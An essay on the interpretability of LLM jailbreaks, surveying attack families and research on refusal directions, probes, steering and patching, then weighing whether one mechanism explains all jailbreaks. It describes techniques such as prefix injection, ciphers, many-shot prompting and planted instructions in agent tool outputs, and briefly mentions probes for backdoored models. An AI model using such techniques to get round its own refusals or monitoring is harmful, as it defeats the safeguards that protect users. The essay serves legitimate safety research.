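# Whether one mechanism should be expected to explain all successful jailbreaks

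## Jailbreaks and how their causes are studied

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained language model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Companies that turn language models into chat assistants give them extra training so that they decline to help with things like weapons, fraud and abuse. Jailbreaks get past that training through the input alone. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to August 2026 and catalogued 116 distinct attacks and 63 defences.

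On the surface the attacks have little in common. One tells the model a story, another writes the request in cipher, a third tacks on a string of gibberish. Researchers have been looking inside models to find out whether all of these exploit the same weakness, and they disagree. (Someone who holds a copy of a model can also strip out its refusals by editing its weights, the learned numbers that define it. Weight changes are a separate matter, since the altered model no longer needs any trick in the prompt.)

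### How a model learns to refuse

A model that has only been trained on large amounts of general text refuses fairly few requests. Developers then use supervised fine-tuning, in which they show the model requests paired with good answers and adjust its weights to make those answers more likely. If some of the requests are harmful and the paired answers are refusals, the model learns to refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on experiments from 2023, reports that a training set with about 5% refusals is often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes its own answers, a scoring model grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

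For years, models were trained either to comply or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how this can go wrong. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a request for technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge when it was phrased as a dry engineering calculation, but refused to give the same details in response to a plain how-to question. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a training reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A seriously unsafe answer gets no reward however useful it is, while a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details can get a high one.

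How well a model resists jailbreaks depends heavily on how it is trained. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the same base models in three ways and then attacked them. On 420 harmful prompts, some plain and some disguised, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 65.5% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning cut that to 34.3%, fine-tuning on written-out safety reasoning to 6.7%, and preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, to 1.2%. However, the preference-optimised model still complied with 21.8% of 2,000 adversarial prompts from a different collection. It also refused about a third of a set of harmless questions that merely sound alarming.

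### Attack families and success rates

An attack family is a group of jailbreaks that make the same kind of change to the request. The main ones are these:

- Role-play attacks wrap the request in a fiction or give the model a character to play.
- Encoding attacks disguise the wording, through ciphers, odd spelling, pictures made of text characters, or a language that is rare in the training data.
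- Prefix attacks press the model to begin its answer with words of agreement.
- Optimised-text attacks use a search algorithm to find a string, often nonsense, that makes compliance more likely.
- Rewriting attacks have a second model rephrase the request repeatedly until a version gets through.
- Many-shot attacks fill the prompt with examples of an assistant complying.
- Multi-turn attacks spread the request over several messages, or split it into pieces that look innocent alone.
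- Agent attacks plant instructions in material that a model reads while carrying out a task, such as the output of a tool or its own stored notes.

Researchers score an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gives the harmful answer. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests on five open models. The median method worked between 2% and 26% of the time, depending on the model. The best method for each model worked 14% of the time on the most resistant model and over 90% on the least resistant. Prefix injection did best on two of the models, while a request for an encyclopedia-style article did best on another.

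It is hard to judge whether a jailbreak has succeeded. The simplest method is to search the answer for stock phrases of refusal. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a list of 30 such phrases, and acknowledges that this misclassifies answers in which a model apologises and then complies, or refuses in an unusual way. Phrase-matching also cannot distinguish a harmful answer from nonsense, so most studies now have another model read the answer, either instead or as well. The choice of method also affects explanations of jailbreaks, because the mechanism that stops a model from apologising may differ from the one that makes it produce something dangerous.

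Mia and colleagues add a warning about agents, which are models that plan and use tools. A filter that catches the final answer can lower the success rate even if the agent's plan, stored memory or tool use is still unsafe.

### Hidden states and directions

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called its hidden state, which it passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention component, which carries information between tokens, and a small network that transforms each token's information separately. Both add their output to the hidden state instead of replacing it. Llama 3.1 8B, which researchers often test, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Anything that makes an assistant more likely to refuse or comply must therefore affect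 these numbers by the time it is about to write its first word.

A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a line through that space along which some property, such as harmfulness, appears to vary. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models store concepts as directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and lists a fair number of exceptions.

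The standard recipe for finding a direction is very simple. Run the model on a batch of harmful requests and a batch of harmless ones, then take the difference in means:

*r* = (average hidden state on harmful requests) − (average hidden state on harmless requests)

In a toy version, each hidden state has two numbers. Two harmful requests are at (4, 5) and (6, 3), and two harmless ones are at (0, 2) and (2, 0). The averages are (5, 4) and (1, 1), so their difference *r* is (4, 3), which has length 5. Scaled to length 1, it becomes (0.8, 0.6). A request's score is 0.8 times its first number plus 0.6 times its second. The harmful requests score 6.2 and 6.6, and the harmless ones score 1.2 and 1.6. Adding *r* to the harmless request at (2, 0) moves it to (6, 3), the same point as one of the harmful requests. Removing the direction means subtracting each point's component along *r*, after which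 every request scores zero.

If disguising the harmful request at (4, 5) moves it to (2, 1), its score falls from 6.2 to 2.2, close to the scores of the harmless requests, and that drop along *r* is a natural explanation of why the model complied. If the disguise instead moves the request to (1, 9), the request has moved further, but it still scores 6.2 because it moved at a right angle to *r*. If the model complies in this second case, a drop along *r* cannot be the reason. Much of the argument over jailbreaks is about which of these two cases real attacks resemble.

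Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used 128 requests of each kind to compute *r* at every layer and at several token positions just after the user's text. They tested each candidate and chose as their refusal direction the one that best turned refusal off when they removed it and on when they added it, with little other change in behaviour. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) follows the same procedure with 450 requests of each kind.

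Subtracting the averages doesn't show whether *r* represents the harmfulness of the request or the coming refusal, because a safety-trained model refuses most plainly harmful requests and answers most harmless ones. Testing the candidate directions helps, but a direction that represented only harmfulness might also increase refusals. The direction also depends on the training. Nguyen and colleagues found that three training methods gave the same base model three different refusal directions, and the pattern held in all three model families they tried. So a finding about how refusal works in one model may not carry over to another, which makes a single explanation of jailbreaks harder to support.

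### Four tools, and what each can show

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's hidden states. Kirch and colleagues trained probes on the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict whether the jailbreak would work. On attack types seen in training, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three of the five models and at least 70% for the other two.

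A probe that predicts jailbreak success well may not have picked up anything about why the attacks work. Success rates differ enormously between attack methods, so the probe could do well just by identifying the method. The hidden state might also contain the information without any later layer using it. Barez and colleagues describe a probe for models with a secret trigger for bad behaviour. Its builders fitted it on generic yes-or-no answers about doing something dangerous, with no examples of the trigger or the behaviour, and it still picked out the triggered cases almost perfectly. The probe is useful as an alarm, but it reveals next to nothing about how the behaviour comes about. A standard check on probes is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well, the probe's own flexibility explains most of its accuracy.

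*Before the Last Token* (2026) examined jailbreaks that a probe failed to detect in three models. The hidden states for these jailbreaks had moved away from the direction that separates ordinary harmful requests from benign ones. They still differed from those for benign requests on average, but only about 2% to 4% of that difference lay in the part of the space the probe could measure.

Researchers using a probe have to know in advance what they are looking for, but with a sparse autoencoder they don't. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each hidden state as a sum of just a few of them. Researchers call these directions features and label each one, for example as "violence" or "fiction", by looking at the text that activates it. The result is far easier to read than 4,096 raw numbers, but the labels are guesses that need testing. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues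 (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and found many ways the method can go wrong. The autoencoder may split one concept over several features, or fold a general concept into a more specific feature, so an inactive feature does not prove that the information is missing. In some tests, features from randomised models got about the same interpretability scores as features from trained ones, which casts doubt on the scores.

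To show that something causes a jailbreak to succeed, researchers have to change it and see what happens. Steering changes a model's hidden states while it runs by adding or subtracting a multiple of a direction. When Arditi and colleagues added their refusal direction, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. The direction clearly influences refusal, but it is harder to say whether it is what normally produces refusal. Steering may affect several features at once or work through a mechanism that the model does not ordinarily use, and steering too strongly produces nonsense.

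Patching copies part of the hidden state from one run into another. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) starts with a request that the model refuses and a jailbroken version that it answers, and copies pieces of the first run into the second. If the model goes back to refusing, the jailbreak had changed something in those pieces that matters for the outcome. Because the copied values come from a real run, they are less likely than a steering push to put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. However, two prompts of different lengths have no natural token-by-token match, so Kumar and Ahuja have to stretch or shrink the original to fit.

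A patch can change a model's answer without showing how the model normally reaches it. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a known example in which the patch activates a previously dormant path. Conversely, removing a part the model uses may change nothing if the model has a backup route. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should state such assumptions explicitly, for example that a patch has not activated a parallel circuit. Some papers are already suitably cautious about causal claims. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) reports that the split between refused and answered prompts was more disrupted in one small model than in another, but adds that this does not establish the main reason jailbreaks work, and that a causal claim would need patching.

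### The dispute

Kirch and colleagues named the view that the features behind successful jailbreaks are shared across types of attack the "universality hypothesis". They trace it, stated or implied, through several earlier papers, including the one by Arditi and colleagues. If the hypothesis is true, simple defences should generalise, because monitoring or blocking the shared features should also stop attacks that nobody has invented yet. If it is false, a defence built against current attacks may do little against new ones.

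Kirch and colleagues argue against a single mechanism for all successful jailbreaks, mainly because their probes did poorly on attack types left out of training. They call a feature "universal" only if it is simple enough for current probes to detect, so their probes could have missed a shared feature. Kumar and Ahuja also doubt explanations meant to cover every jailbreak, and look for the causes of each success separately. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt had already proposed two causes in a well-known 2023 theory.

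However, the two sides sometimes argue about different things. Arditi and colleagues make a claim about refusal in their title, and a single direction could control refusal even if attacks affected that direction in many different ways. "One mechanism" may mean a final step shared by all successful jailbreaks, or a whole causal route from the prompt to the harmful answer. It may also mean a general principle, such as a flaw in safety training, that operates differently inside the model from one attack to the next.

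## What philosophers require of an explanation that covers many cases

Whether all jailbreaks share a mechanism depends partly on what counts as a mechanism and on what an explanation gains by covering many cases. Philosophers of science have debated both questions for decades, mostly using examples from biology and physics. Their arguments can't show how a language model works, but they help distinguish findings that would support a single explanation from findings that would fit almost any view.

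### Mechanisms

A mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised so that they produce a phenomenon. Many philosophers start from Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver's 2000 definition, which adds that a mechanism should produce regular changes from a set-up to an end state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) compares this definition with two others and finds that all three include a phenomenon, parts, causes and organisation. The parts that produce a nerve impulse, for instance, include channels in the cell membrane, which must open and close in the right order.

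The phenomenon being explained determines what belongs to the mechanism. The mechanism of protein synthesis, for example, excludes anything in a cell that makes no difference to protein synthesis. Researchers can describe a jailbreak in more than one way, so two of them could count different numbers of mechanisms in the same model and both be right. If the phenomenon is that the model fails to open with a refusal, a few components late in the network might be the whole mechanism every time. If it is that the model gives a detailed and accurate harmful answer, the mechanism must also include whatever the model uses to decode a cipher or stay in character, and those abilities differ from attack to attack.

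The same entry distinguishes mechanisms that produce an outcome, such as the chain of events by which a virus causes symptoms, from mechanisms that underlie a standing capacity such as working memory. Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction may be part of the mechanism that underlies a model's capacity to refuse. Kirch and colleagues asked about the chain of events that leads from a particular prompt to a harmful answer.

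The requirement that mechanisms be regular causes another difficulty. Machamer, Darden and Craver wrote that mechanisms work in the same way "always or for the most part" under the same conditions, but most jailbreak methods fail most of the time. The philosopher Beate Krickel reversed the requirement, so that when the phenomenon occurs, the mechanism was typically acting. This suits the one-mechanism view much better, because someone who thinks every successful jailbreak works by suppressing a refusal signal doesn't have to claim that suppressing it always produces a harmful answer. Failed attacks are then no evidence against the view, but one well-documented success that left the signal intact would refute it, since the view is about all successes.

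Jailbreaks also have a structure that philosophers call double prevention. The attack prevents a refusal that would have prevented the harmful answer. There are usually many ways to prevent something, so finding the refusal signal missing in every successful jailbreak would be fairly weak evidence that the same thing had removed it each time.

Craver and several others use James Woodward's interventionist account of causation, on which a cause is something whose manipulation changes the effect. Moving the needle of a barometer doesn't change the weather, so the needle is not a cause of storms, however well it predicts them. A probe could similarly pick out a feature that predicts jailbreaks without causing them, which is why researchers also intervene on a model's activations by steering and patching.

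Even a successful manipulation can mislead, because a strong push along the refusal direction might make a model refuse a jailbroken prompt whatever the attack had done to it. A better test changes the score by the same amount as the attack did. In the earlier toy example, a disguise lowered a request's score on the refusal direction from 6.2 to 2.2. If that drop explains the jailbreak, subtracting 4.0 from the undisguised request's score should make the model comply, and adding 4.0 to the disguised request's score should make it refuse. If only a much larger push works, something else in the attack probably contributed.

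Philosophers disagree about how much detail a mechanistic explanation needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), Craver called a well-known model of the nerve impulse a "mechanism sketch" because it gave a role to membrane channels but did not specify the molecules that open and close them. Critics reply that leaving out detail sometimes improves an explanation. By Craver's standard, "the attack lowers the refusal score" is also a sketch, since it does not specify which components set the score or how the prompt affects them. Two attacks can both fit this sketch but lower the score in quite different ways.

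Michael Strevens has a rule for how much detail an explanation can leave out. An explanation of why a window broke can omit the exact pattern of the cracks, because the window would have broken anyway. But it shouldn't merge a thrown rock and a sonic boom into one cause, "rock or boom", because the underlying physical processes are too different. Strevens calls this requirement cohesion. To apply it to jailbreaks, researchers would need an agreed measure of how close two routes through a network are, and they don't have one.

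### Unification

Other philosophers judge an explanation by how much it covers. Unification means explaining many phenomena with few patterns of reasoning, as Newton did when he explained the motion of planets and falling objects with the same laws. In *Unification and the Myth of Purely Reductive Understanding* (2020), Shaffer traces the modern theory of unification to Michael Friedman, who proposed in 1974 that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent phenomena people have to accept as given. Philip Kitcher found technical faults in Friedman's version, offered a replacement in *Explanatory Unification* (1981), and extended it in *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure* (1989).

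Kitcher's ideal is to derive as many conclusions as possible from as few argument patterns as possible, with each pattern as stringent as possible. An argument pattern is a series of sentences with letters in place of specific terms, plus filling instructions for what may replace each letter and a note of which sentences are premises and which follow from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* uses the example that organisms with two copies of the sickling gene variant develop sickle cell anaemia. With letters, this becomes "organisms with two copies of A develop P", where A must be a gene variant and P a trait. A pattern is more stringent the more it restricts the arguments that can fit it.

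Kitcher used this idea to solve an old puzzle. Anyone can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the position of the sun, yet the shadow doesn't explain the height. Kitcher answered that science already explains the sizes of things by how they came into being and what has happened to them since. That pattern covers flagpoles, mountains and stars, so a separate pattern for deriving sizes from shadows would add to the number of patterns without producing any new conclusions.

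A low refusal score measured late in the network could be merely an effect of earlier layers having already determined that the model will comply. Researchers could then use the score to predict every success, on every attack family, without having found what made any of the attacks work.

Critics doubt that unification can rule such cases out. In *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry*, Barnes argued that Kitcher's theory can't account for why explanation runs in only one direction. An astronomer can use Newton's laws to calculate the planets' future positions from their present ones, or their present positions from their future ones. Both calculations use the same laws and the same kinds of premise, so they unify equally well, but most people think only the one that runs forwards in time explains anything. Kitcher wanted to recover ordinary judgements about causes, and his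 theory fails to do so here, even if fundamental physics has no preferred direction.

Shaffer adds that a small set of basic assumptions may be incomprehensible or false. A community could attribute everything to one inscrutable power and have a unified system that gives no understanding. He also sees no general reason to think the world is simple, so a simpler account isn't necessarily more likely to be true. If Barnes and Shaffer are right, unifying many cases is not enough to explain them.

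Covering many cases doesn't seem to be necessary for an explanation either. Michael Scriven explained an ink spill by saying that his knee hit the desk and caused the inkwell to tip over. This explains the spill without showing that anything else fits the same pattern. Scriven aimed the example at an older theory, on which every explanation must contain a law, and the theory's main defender, Carl Hempel, replied that the word "caused" implies an unstated law. Still, it seems that someone can understand the spill without connecting it to other spills. If so, Kumar and Ahuja are looking for a respectable kind of explanation when they search for the cause of each jailbreak separately, even if the causes never add up to a general theory.

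### When a geometric account is empty

Kitcher also had to deal with spurious unification. One example is the pattern "α, therefore α", with the instruction that any true sentence may replace α. This pattern yields every truth, which looks like perfect unification but explains nothing. Kitcher therefore required patterns to be stringent, so that one with such permissive instructions gets no credit for how much it covers. He dismissed the theological version, in which divine will accounts for every fact, on the same grounds. But as Shaffer points out, Kitcher never defined stringency exactly, and he had no general rule for weighing it against the number of patterns or conclusions. So his theory doesn't determine whether one loose account of all jailbreaks is better than three strict accounts of some of them.

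It does expose a weakness in the broadest geometric account, which says that every successful jailbreak moves the model's hidden states into a compliant region. Written as an argument pattern, it looks like this:

1. Attack A moves the hidden states into region R.
2. The model complies whenever its hidden states are in R.
3. Therefore the model complies under attack A.

If R may be any region from which the model complies, the pattern can't fail. Let *h*(*x*) stand for all the hidden states the model computes from a prompt *x*, and let *g* stand for the rest of the computation, so that the answer is *g*(*h*(*x*)). If R is the set of all hidden states for which *g* gives a harmful answer, then a prompt *x* succeeds exactly when *h*(*x*) is in R. This holds for any attack on any model, even a model with a thousand unrelated weaknesses. Models usually pick words partly at random, which makes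 the boundary of R less sharp but doesn't make the claim easier to refute. Most studies look at only one token and one layer. The claim is then only nearly true by definition, because information can also reach the answer through other tokens.

Restricting R to a simple shape helps less than one might expect. In two dimensions, a straight line can separate any three points into any two groups, as long as the points don't all lie on one line. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can do the same for up to 4,097 points, unless they are specially aligned. Someone could take the 256 requests that Arditi and colleagues used to compute their direction, label each "complies" or "refuses" by tossing a coin, and almost certainly find a flat boundary that separates the two groups perfectly. A clean separation in the data used to find the boundary is therefore no evidence of a shared mechanism.

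The claim becomes informative when, before seeing the results, researchers name the direction, the layer and the token position and predict which attacks from a held-out family will succeed. In the toy example, suppose they fix the direction and predict compliance for any harmful request that scores below 4. The disguise that lowered the score to 2.2 should then succeed, and the one that left it at 6.2 should fail. If the second one succeeds, the prediction was wrong. A researcher with the loose pattern could instead redraw R to include the new point.

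| Version of the geometric claim | What researchers fix in advance | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks reach some compliant region | Nothing | Nothing |
| A flat boundary separates successes from failures in one set of prompts | The shape of the boundary | Successes and failures that no flat boundary can separate, which is unlikely with few prompts |
| Successful jailbreaks lower the score on a named direction | Direction, layer, token position and cut-off | A success with a high score |
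| The same drop explains held-out attack families | All of the above, and the size of the intervention | A held-out success with a high score, or no refusal after the score is restored |

Much geometric research is about the stricter versions, which can be surprising. A direction computed from the hidden states for plain requests need not have anything to do with jailbreaks that use ciphers or invented characters. If it predicted success for both kinds, and restoring it stopped both, that would be a discovery. The triviality objection applies only to researchers who find that successful jailbreaks lie somewhere in the space and treat this as the explanation.

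### Pluralism

Explanatory pluralism is the view that some phenomena need several explanations that do not reduce to one. Sandra Mitchell, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, has defended a version she calls integrative pluralism. Her paper *Why integrative pluralism?* uses the example of division of labour in insect colonies. In both ants and bees, the tasks an individual does depend on its age, learning and surroundings. One model explains the division of labour by genetic differences within the colony. It suits honeybees, but it often can't apply to ants, because most ant colonies have very little genetic diversity. Division of labour therefore has different explanations in different species, even though it looks like a single phenomenon.

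She still holds that there is one correct account of how the causes combine in honeybees, and that rival accounts of honeybees compete. The plurality is in the general models, each of which describes what one cause would do if nothing interfered. Explaining a particular case means working out which models apply and how their causes interact. A jailbreak that combines a fictional setting with an instruction to begin by agreeing might call for two such models, while a cipher calls for a third.

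Mitchell describes several ways to combine models. Sometimes the contributions add up, like forces acting on an object. This would be easy to check for jailbreaks. If a fictional setting lowers the refusal score by 1.5 and a demand for agreement lowers it by 1, the two together should lower it by 2.5. Sometimes researchers can build a joint model of several features of a process, which Mitchell calls local theoretical unification. In very messy cases, such as the changing fish population of Lake Erie, they have to assemble the causes for that one case, and the result is unlikely to apply to another lake.

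Mitchell (2023), in *The landscape of integrative pluralism*, accepts unification where it works but objects to treating it as the only proper goal. All models leave things out, and what one model omits may be the main concern of another, so she expects "islands of local unification" instead of a single final theory. On this view, a direction that explained all role-play attacks and no others would be an achievement, and its failure to explain cipher attacks would be a normal scientific result.

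An obvious objection to this position is that it is hard to disagree with. In *Biological Complexity and Integrative Pluralism*, a review of Mitchell's 2003 book, Plutynski asked how the position differs from a cautious endorsement of unification. Pluralism about jailbreaks can also be empty, because any two prompts differ in some detail of how the model processes them, so a pluralist can always find another mechanism. To avoid this, pluralists must also make predictions that could turn out to be false, such as that an intervention which stops role-play attacks will leave cipher attacks working.

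In *Pluralism and complexity without integration?* (2023), Deulofeu and Suárez object that Mitchell asks for too much integration. They argue that combining explanations from different levels is sometimes undesirable and sometimes impossible. One of their examples is bone fracture. At an intermediate scale, the arrangement of struts and cylinders inside a bone gives density figures that differ between young people, old people and people with osteoporosis, and so helps explain who breaks bones. At the scale of crystals and collagen, models give the same density for everyone. Adding this finer level to the explanation would only obscure the relevant facts with irrelevant ones.

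Their other example is a clash between standards of explanation in stem-cell biology. Most stem-cell biologists want to identify the molecules that let a stem cell renew itself or specialise, so that they can manipulate them. A minority build abstract mathematical models of gene networks and look for general principles. Each group thinks the other's work lacks what an explanation needs, and Deulofeu and Suárez see no way to integrate the two unless one side gives up its standard. They concede that Mitchell could reply that scientists are free to work at one level when their question calls for it, or that apparent conflicts between models may come from biases in the methods and disappear once researchers correct for them.

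Both examples have parallels in jailbreak research. A complete account of every attention component might not explain why fictional settings work, just as studying the crystals doesn't show whose bones are fragile. A theory about conflicting goals in safety training is general in the way the gene-network models are, while patching studies are closer to molecular biology. Both might be good explanations without ever combining into one. Someone who asks for one mechanism should therefore say at which level they expect to find it.

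### Standards for explaining neural networks

Some researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, have begun to apply this philosophy to their own field. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for an explanation to belong to the field. It must be about the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, give a step-by-step causal chain and make testable predictions. A probe's accuracy does not meet the causal condition, and neither does a general principle about why safety training goes wrong if nobody has traced how it operates inside a model. Such a principle might still be true and useful without being a mechanism in their sense.

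Many explanations could meet these conditions, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) also ask how to choose between them. In *Evaluating Explanations*, they collect explanatory virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science and define most of them mathematically. Several of these virtues bear directly on the one-mechanism view.

One is co-explanation, which measures how much better an explanation predicts a set of observations together than it predicts them one by one:

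co-explanation = log [ P(all the observations) / (P(first) × P(second) × …) ]

Each probability assumes that the explanation is true. Suppose it gives each of two attacks a 50% chance of working on a certain request. If the attacks were unrelated, both would work 25% of the time. If the explanation implies a shared weakness that raises this figure to 40%, and both attacks work, it scores log₂(0.40 / 0.25), or about 0.68 bits. The measure of unification is the average of this score over the possible outcomes. Two attacks might also both succeed because the request was only mildly harmful, so a fair comparison needs requests of similar severity.

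Another virtue is fruitfulness, the probability an explanation assigns to observations its proponents did not have when they devised it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare it to performance on a held-out test set, so it is almost exactly the standard a geometric account needs to meet. They also want explanations to be hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. They score an explanation by the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity, and call it hard to vary if every small edit lowers the score. An account whose compliant region researchers redraw after every new attack would do badly, because each change makes it more complicated and researchers can always make another.

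By these standards, they find that current methods neglect simplicity, unification and general laws. Researchers usually study circuits, the sub-networks that carry out particular tasks, one at a time, and don't favour explanations that share parts. Users of sparse autoencoders can enlarge the dictionary of features without a clear justification, so their explanations are often easy to vary. One exception is the work on induction heads, attention components that continue a pattern found earlier in the text and seem to help with many different tasks. But if researchers have mostly studied one behaviour at a time, that may partly explain why the literature reports few shared jailbreak mechanisms.

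Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that explanatory virtues such as simplicity and fruitfulness are signs of truth. Shaffer rejects this for simplicity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no evidence specific to jailbreaks that would settle the disagreement. Fruitfulness has a stronger claim to be a sign of truth, because a successful prediction about an unseen attack is evidence for an explanation whether or not the explanation is simple.

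### How many explanations fit one network

Counting mechanisms assumes that researchers can tell which mechanism a network uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. They used the statistical term "identifiable" for an explanation that is the only candidate to pass the tests for a valid explanation.

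Their main example was a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They trained it to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. The researchers asked which method the network used and where in the network it was carried out.

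They tried the two main strategies in the field. First, they looked for circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed, then worked out which logic gates each circuit's neurons could represent. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, more than 45,000 in total. Second, they started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that matched its intermediate steps, checking that changes to those neurons had the same effects as changes to the algorithm. They tried only two algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, with 159 possible locations between them.

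As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first one. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid match between algorithm and neurons, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Language models are far larger than these networks, which suggests more explanations, but they are also trained on far more tasks, which suggests fewer, so nobody can simply extrapolate from these results.

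Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toys and that a large model cannot be searched exhaustively. But when they trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a disagreement from ordinary research, in which two teams studied the same algorithmic task and reached contradictory explanations that both looked valid.

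Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless argue that each network has one ideal explanation, given by the structure it actually learned. That may be compatible with the XOR results, since there could be one true explanation that the usual tests fail to identify. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask that an explanation match the network's internal steps as well as its outputs, which is stricter than the test for circuits in the XOR study. But the algorithm-first search checked internal steps too and still left 159 candidates. Preferring the smallest circuit didn't narrow the choice to one either.

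For jailbreaks, this means that two research teams could explain the same pair of attacks with valid circuits and disagree about whether the attacks share a mechanism, because they picked different circuits from the many that fit. Counting mechanisms by intervention is less exposed to this problem, because whether a specified change to the hidden states stops both attacks doesn't depend on anyone's choice of circuit. The change has to be selective, since an intervention that made the model refuse everything would stop every attack without showing anything about what they have in common.

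## How other sciences decided between one cause and many

Doctors have long had to decide whether patients with the same symptoms have the same disease, a problem much like deciding whether two jailbreaks work in the same way. In *Explanation in Contexts of Causal Complexity*, the philosopher Lauren Ross distinguishes two kinds of causal complexity, and a condition can have either without the other. She uses "multicausality" for several causes acting together in one case, and "causal heterogeneity" for different cases of the same effect having different causes.

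### Counting causes in medicine

Scurvy is the simplest kind of disease to explain because a lack of vitamin C causes every case, and controlling vitamin C intake is enough to control the disease. Phenylketonuria, a disorder that severely damages the brain, requires both a gene variant and something in the diet, so changing the diet makes a difference only to people with the variant. The disease is multicausal but not heterogeneous, because every case has the same two causes.

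Somewhere between 75 and 300 different mutations can cause retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease of the retina, and each can do so alone. In Parkinson's disease, single gene variants cause some cases, single environmental factors such as pesticides cause others, and combinations of the two cause the rest.

The table adds a hypothetical jailbreak counterpart to each pattern.

| | All cases have the same causes | Cases have different causes |
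|---|---|---|
| One main cause in each case | Scurvy. Every jailbreak would suppress the same refusal signal. | Retinitis pigmentosa. Ciphers would hide the harm, while demands for agreement would suppress refusal. |
| Several causes in each case | Phenylketonuria. Every jailbreak would need both a disguise and pressure to agree. | Probably schizophrenia. Each jailbreak would need a combination, and the combination would vary. |

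Every disease also depends on things like oxygen, so Ross needs a rule for which factors to count. She counts as many as it takes to reliably control whether the disease occurs. The mutation behind Huntington's disease makes it nearly certain in anyone who lives long enough, and people without the mutation almost never get it, so one cause is enough. If restoring the refusal score turned 95% of successful jailbreaks back into refusals, that would look like one main cause. If it worked on only 60%, and researchers also had to restore harm recognition to reach 95%, they should count two.

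Researchers suspect that hundreds of gene variants contribute to some psychiatric disorders, each with a tiny effect. The geneticist David Goldstein complained that "in pointing at everything, genetics would point at nothing". Researchers often respond by looking for a cellular process that all the variants influence and treating that process as the cause. Similarly, someone who finds that half of a model's attention components contribute to a jailbreak might ask what those components compute together.

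Researchers who pool their cases can easily miss that there are several causes. Geneticists often gather people with the same diagnosis and search for variants they have in common. But a mutation may cause retinitis pigmentosa in nearly every family member who carries it and still account for very few cases in the population. Similarly, suppose there are ten equally successful families of jailbreaks, each with its own cause. A component wholly responsible for one family, such as cipher attacks, would explain only a tenth of all successes, and researchers who averaged over all the attacks might dismiss it as minor.

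Ross also warns that symptoms are a poor guide to causes. A jailbreak is defined by its outcome, so the word is closer to the name of a symptom than to a diagnosis. Chloé de Canson, in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, gives the example of "fever of unknown origin", a label for patients who share a symptom and perhaps nothing else. Researchers have to start from a label like this, because they need a category before they can look for its causes. But the fact that all jailbreaks end in compliance is a weak reason to expect them to share a cause.

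### Finding a common step or splitting the category

When a disease turns out to have many different causes, medical researchers sometimes look for a final common pathway, a late step through which all the causes produce the same effect. In 1993, researchers proposed that the many mutations behind retinitis pigmentosa all lead to apoptosis, a regulated form of cell death. If that hypothesis is right, it explains why so many mutations produce the same disease and suggests a treatment that wouldn't have to correct each mutation separately.

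A list of all the mutations would be too long to guide treatment, and it wouldn't explain why such different causes have the same effect. A list of jailbreak causes would leave the same question unanswered. For jailbreaks, the obvious candidate for a common pathway is suppression of refusal, which researchers can test by comparing attack families inside the same model.

The other response is to split the category. After finding different causes of Parkinson's disease, some researchers concluded that it was really several diseases. Splitting restores the rule that each disease has one set of causes, but only by changing what counts as a disease. Someone could likewise keep a single mechanism for jailbreaks by counting only the attacks that work through it as true jailbreaks, but then the claim that one mechanism explains all jailbreaks would be true by definition.

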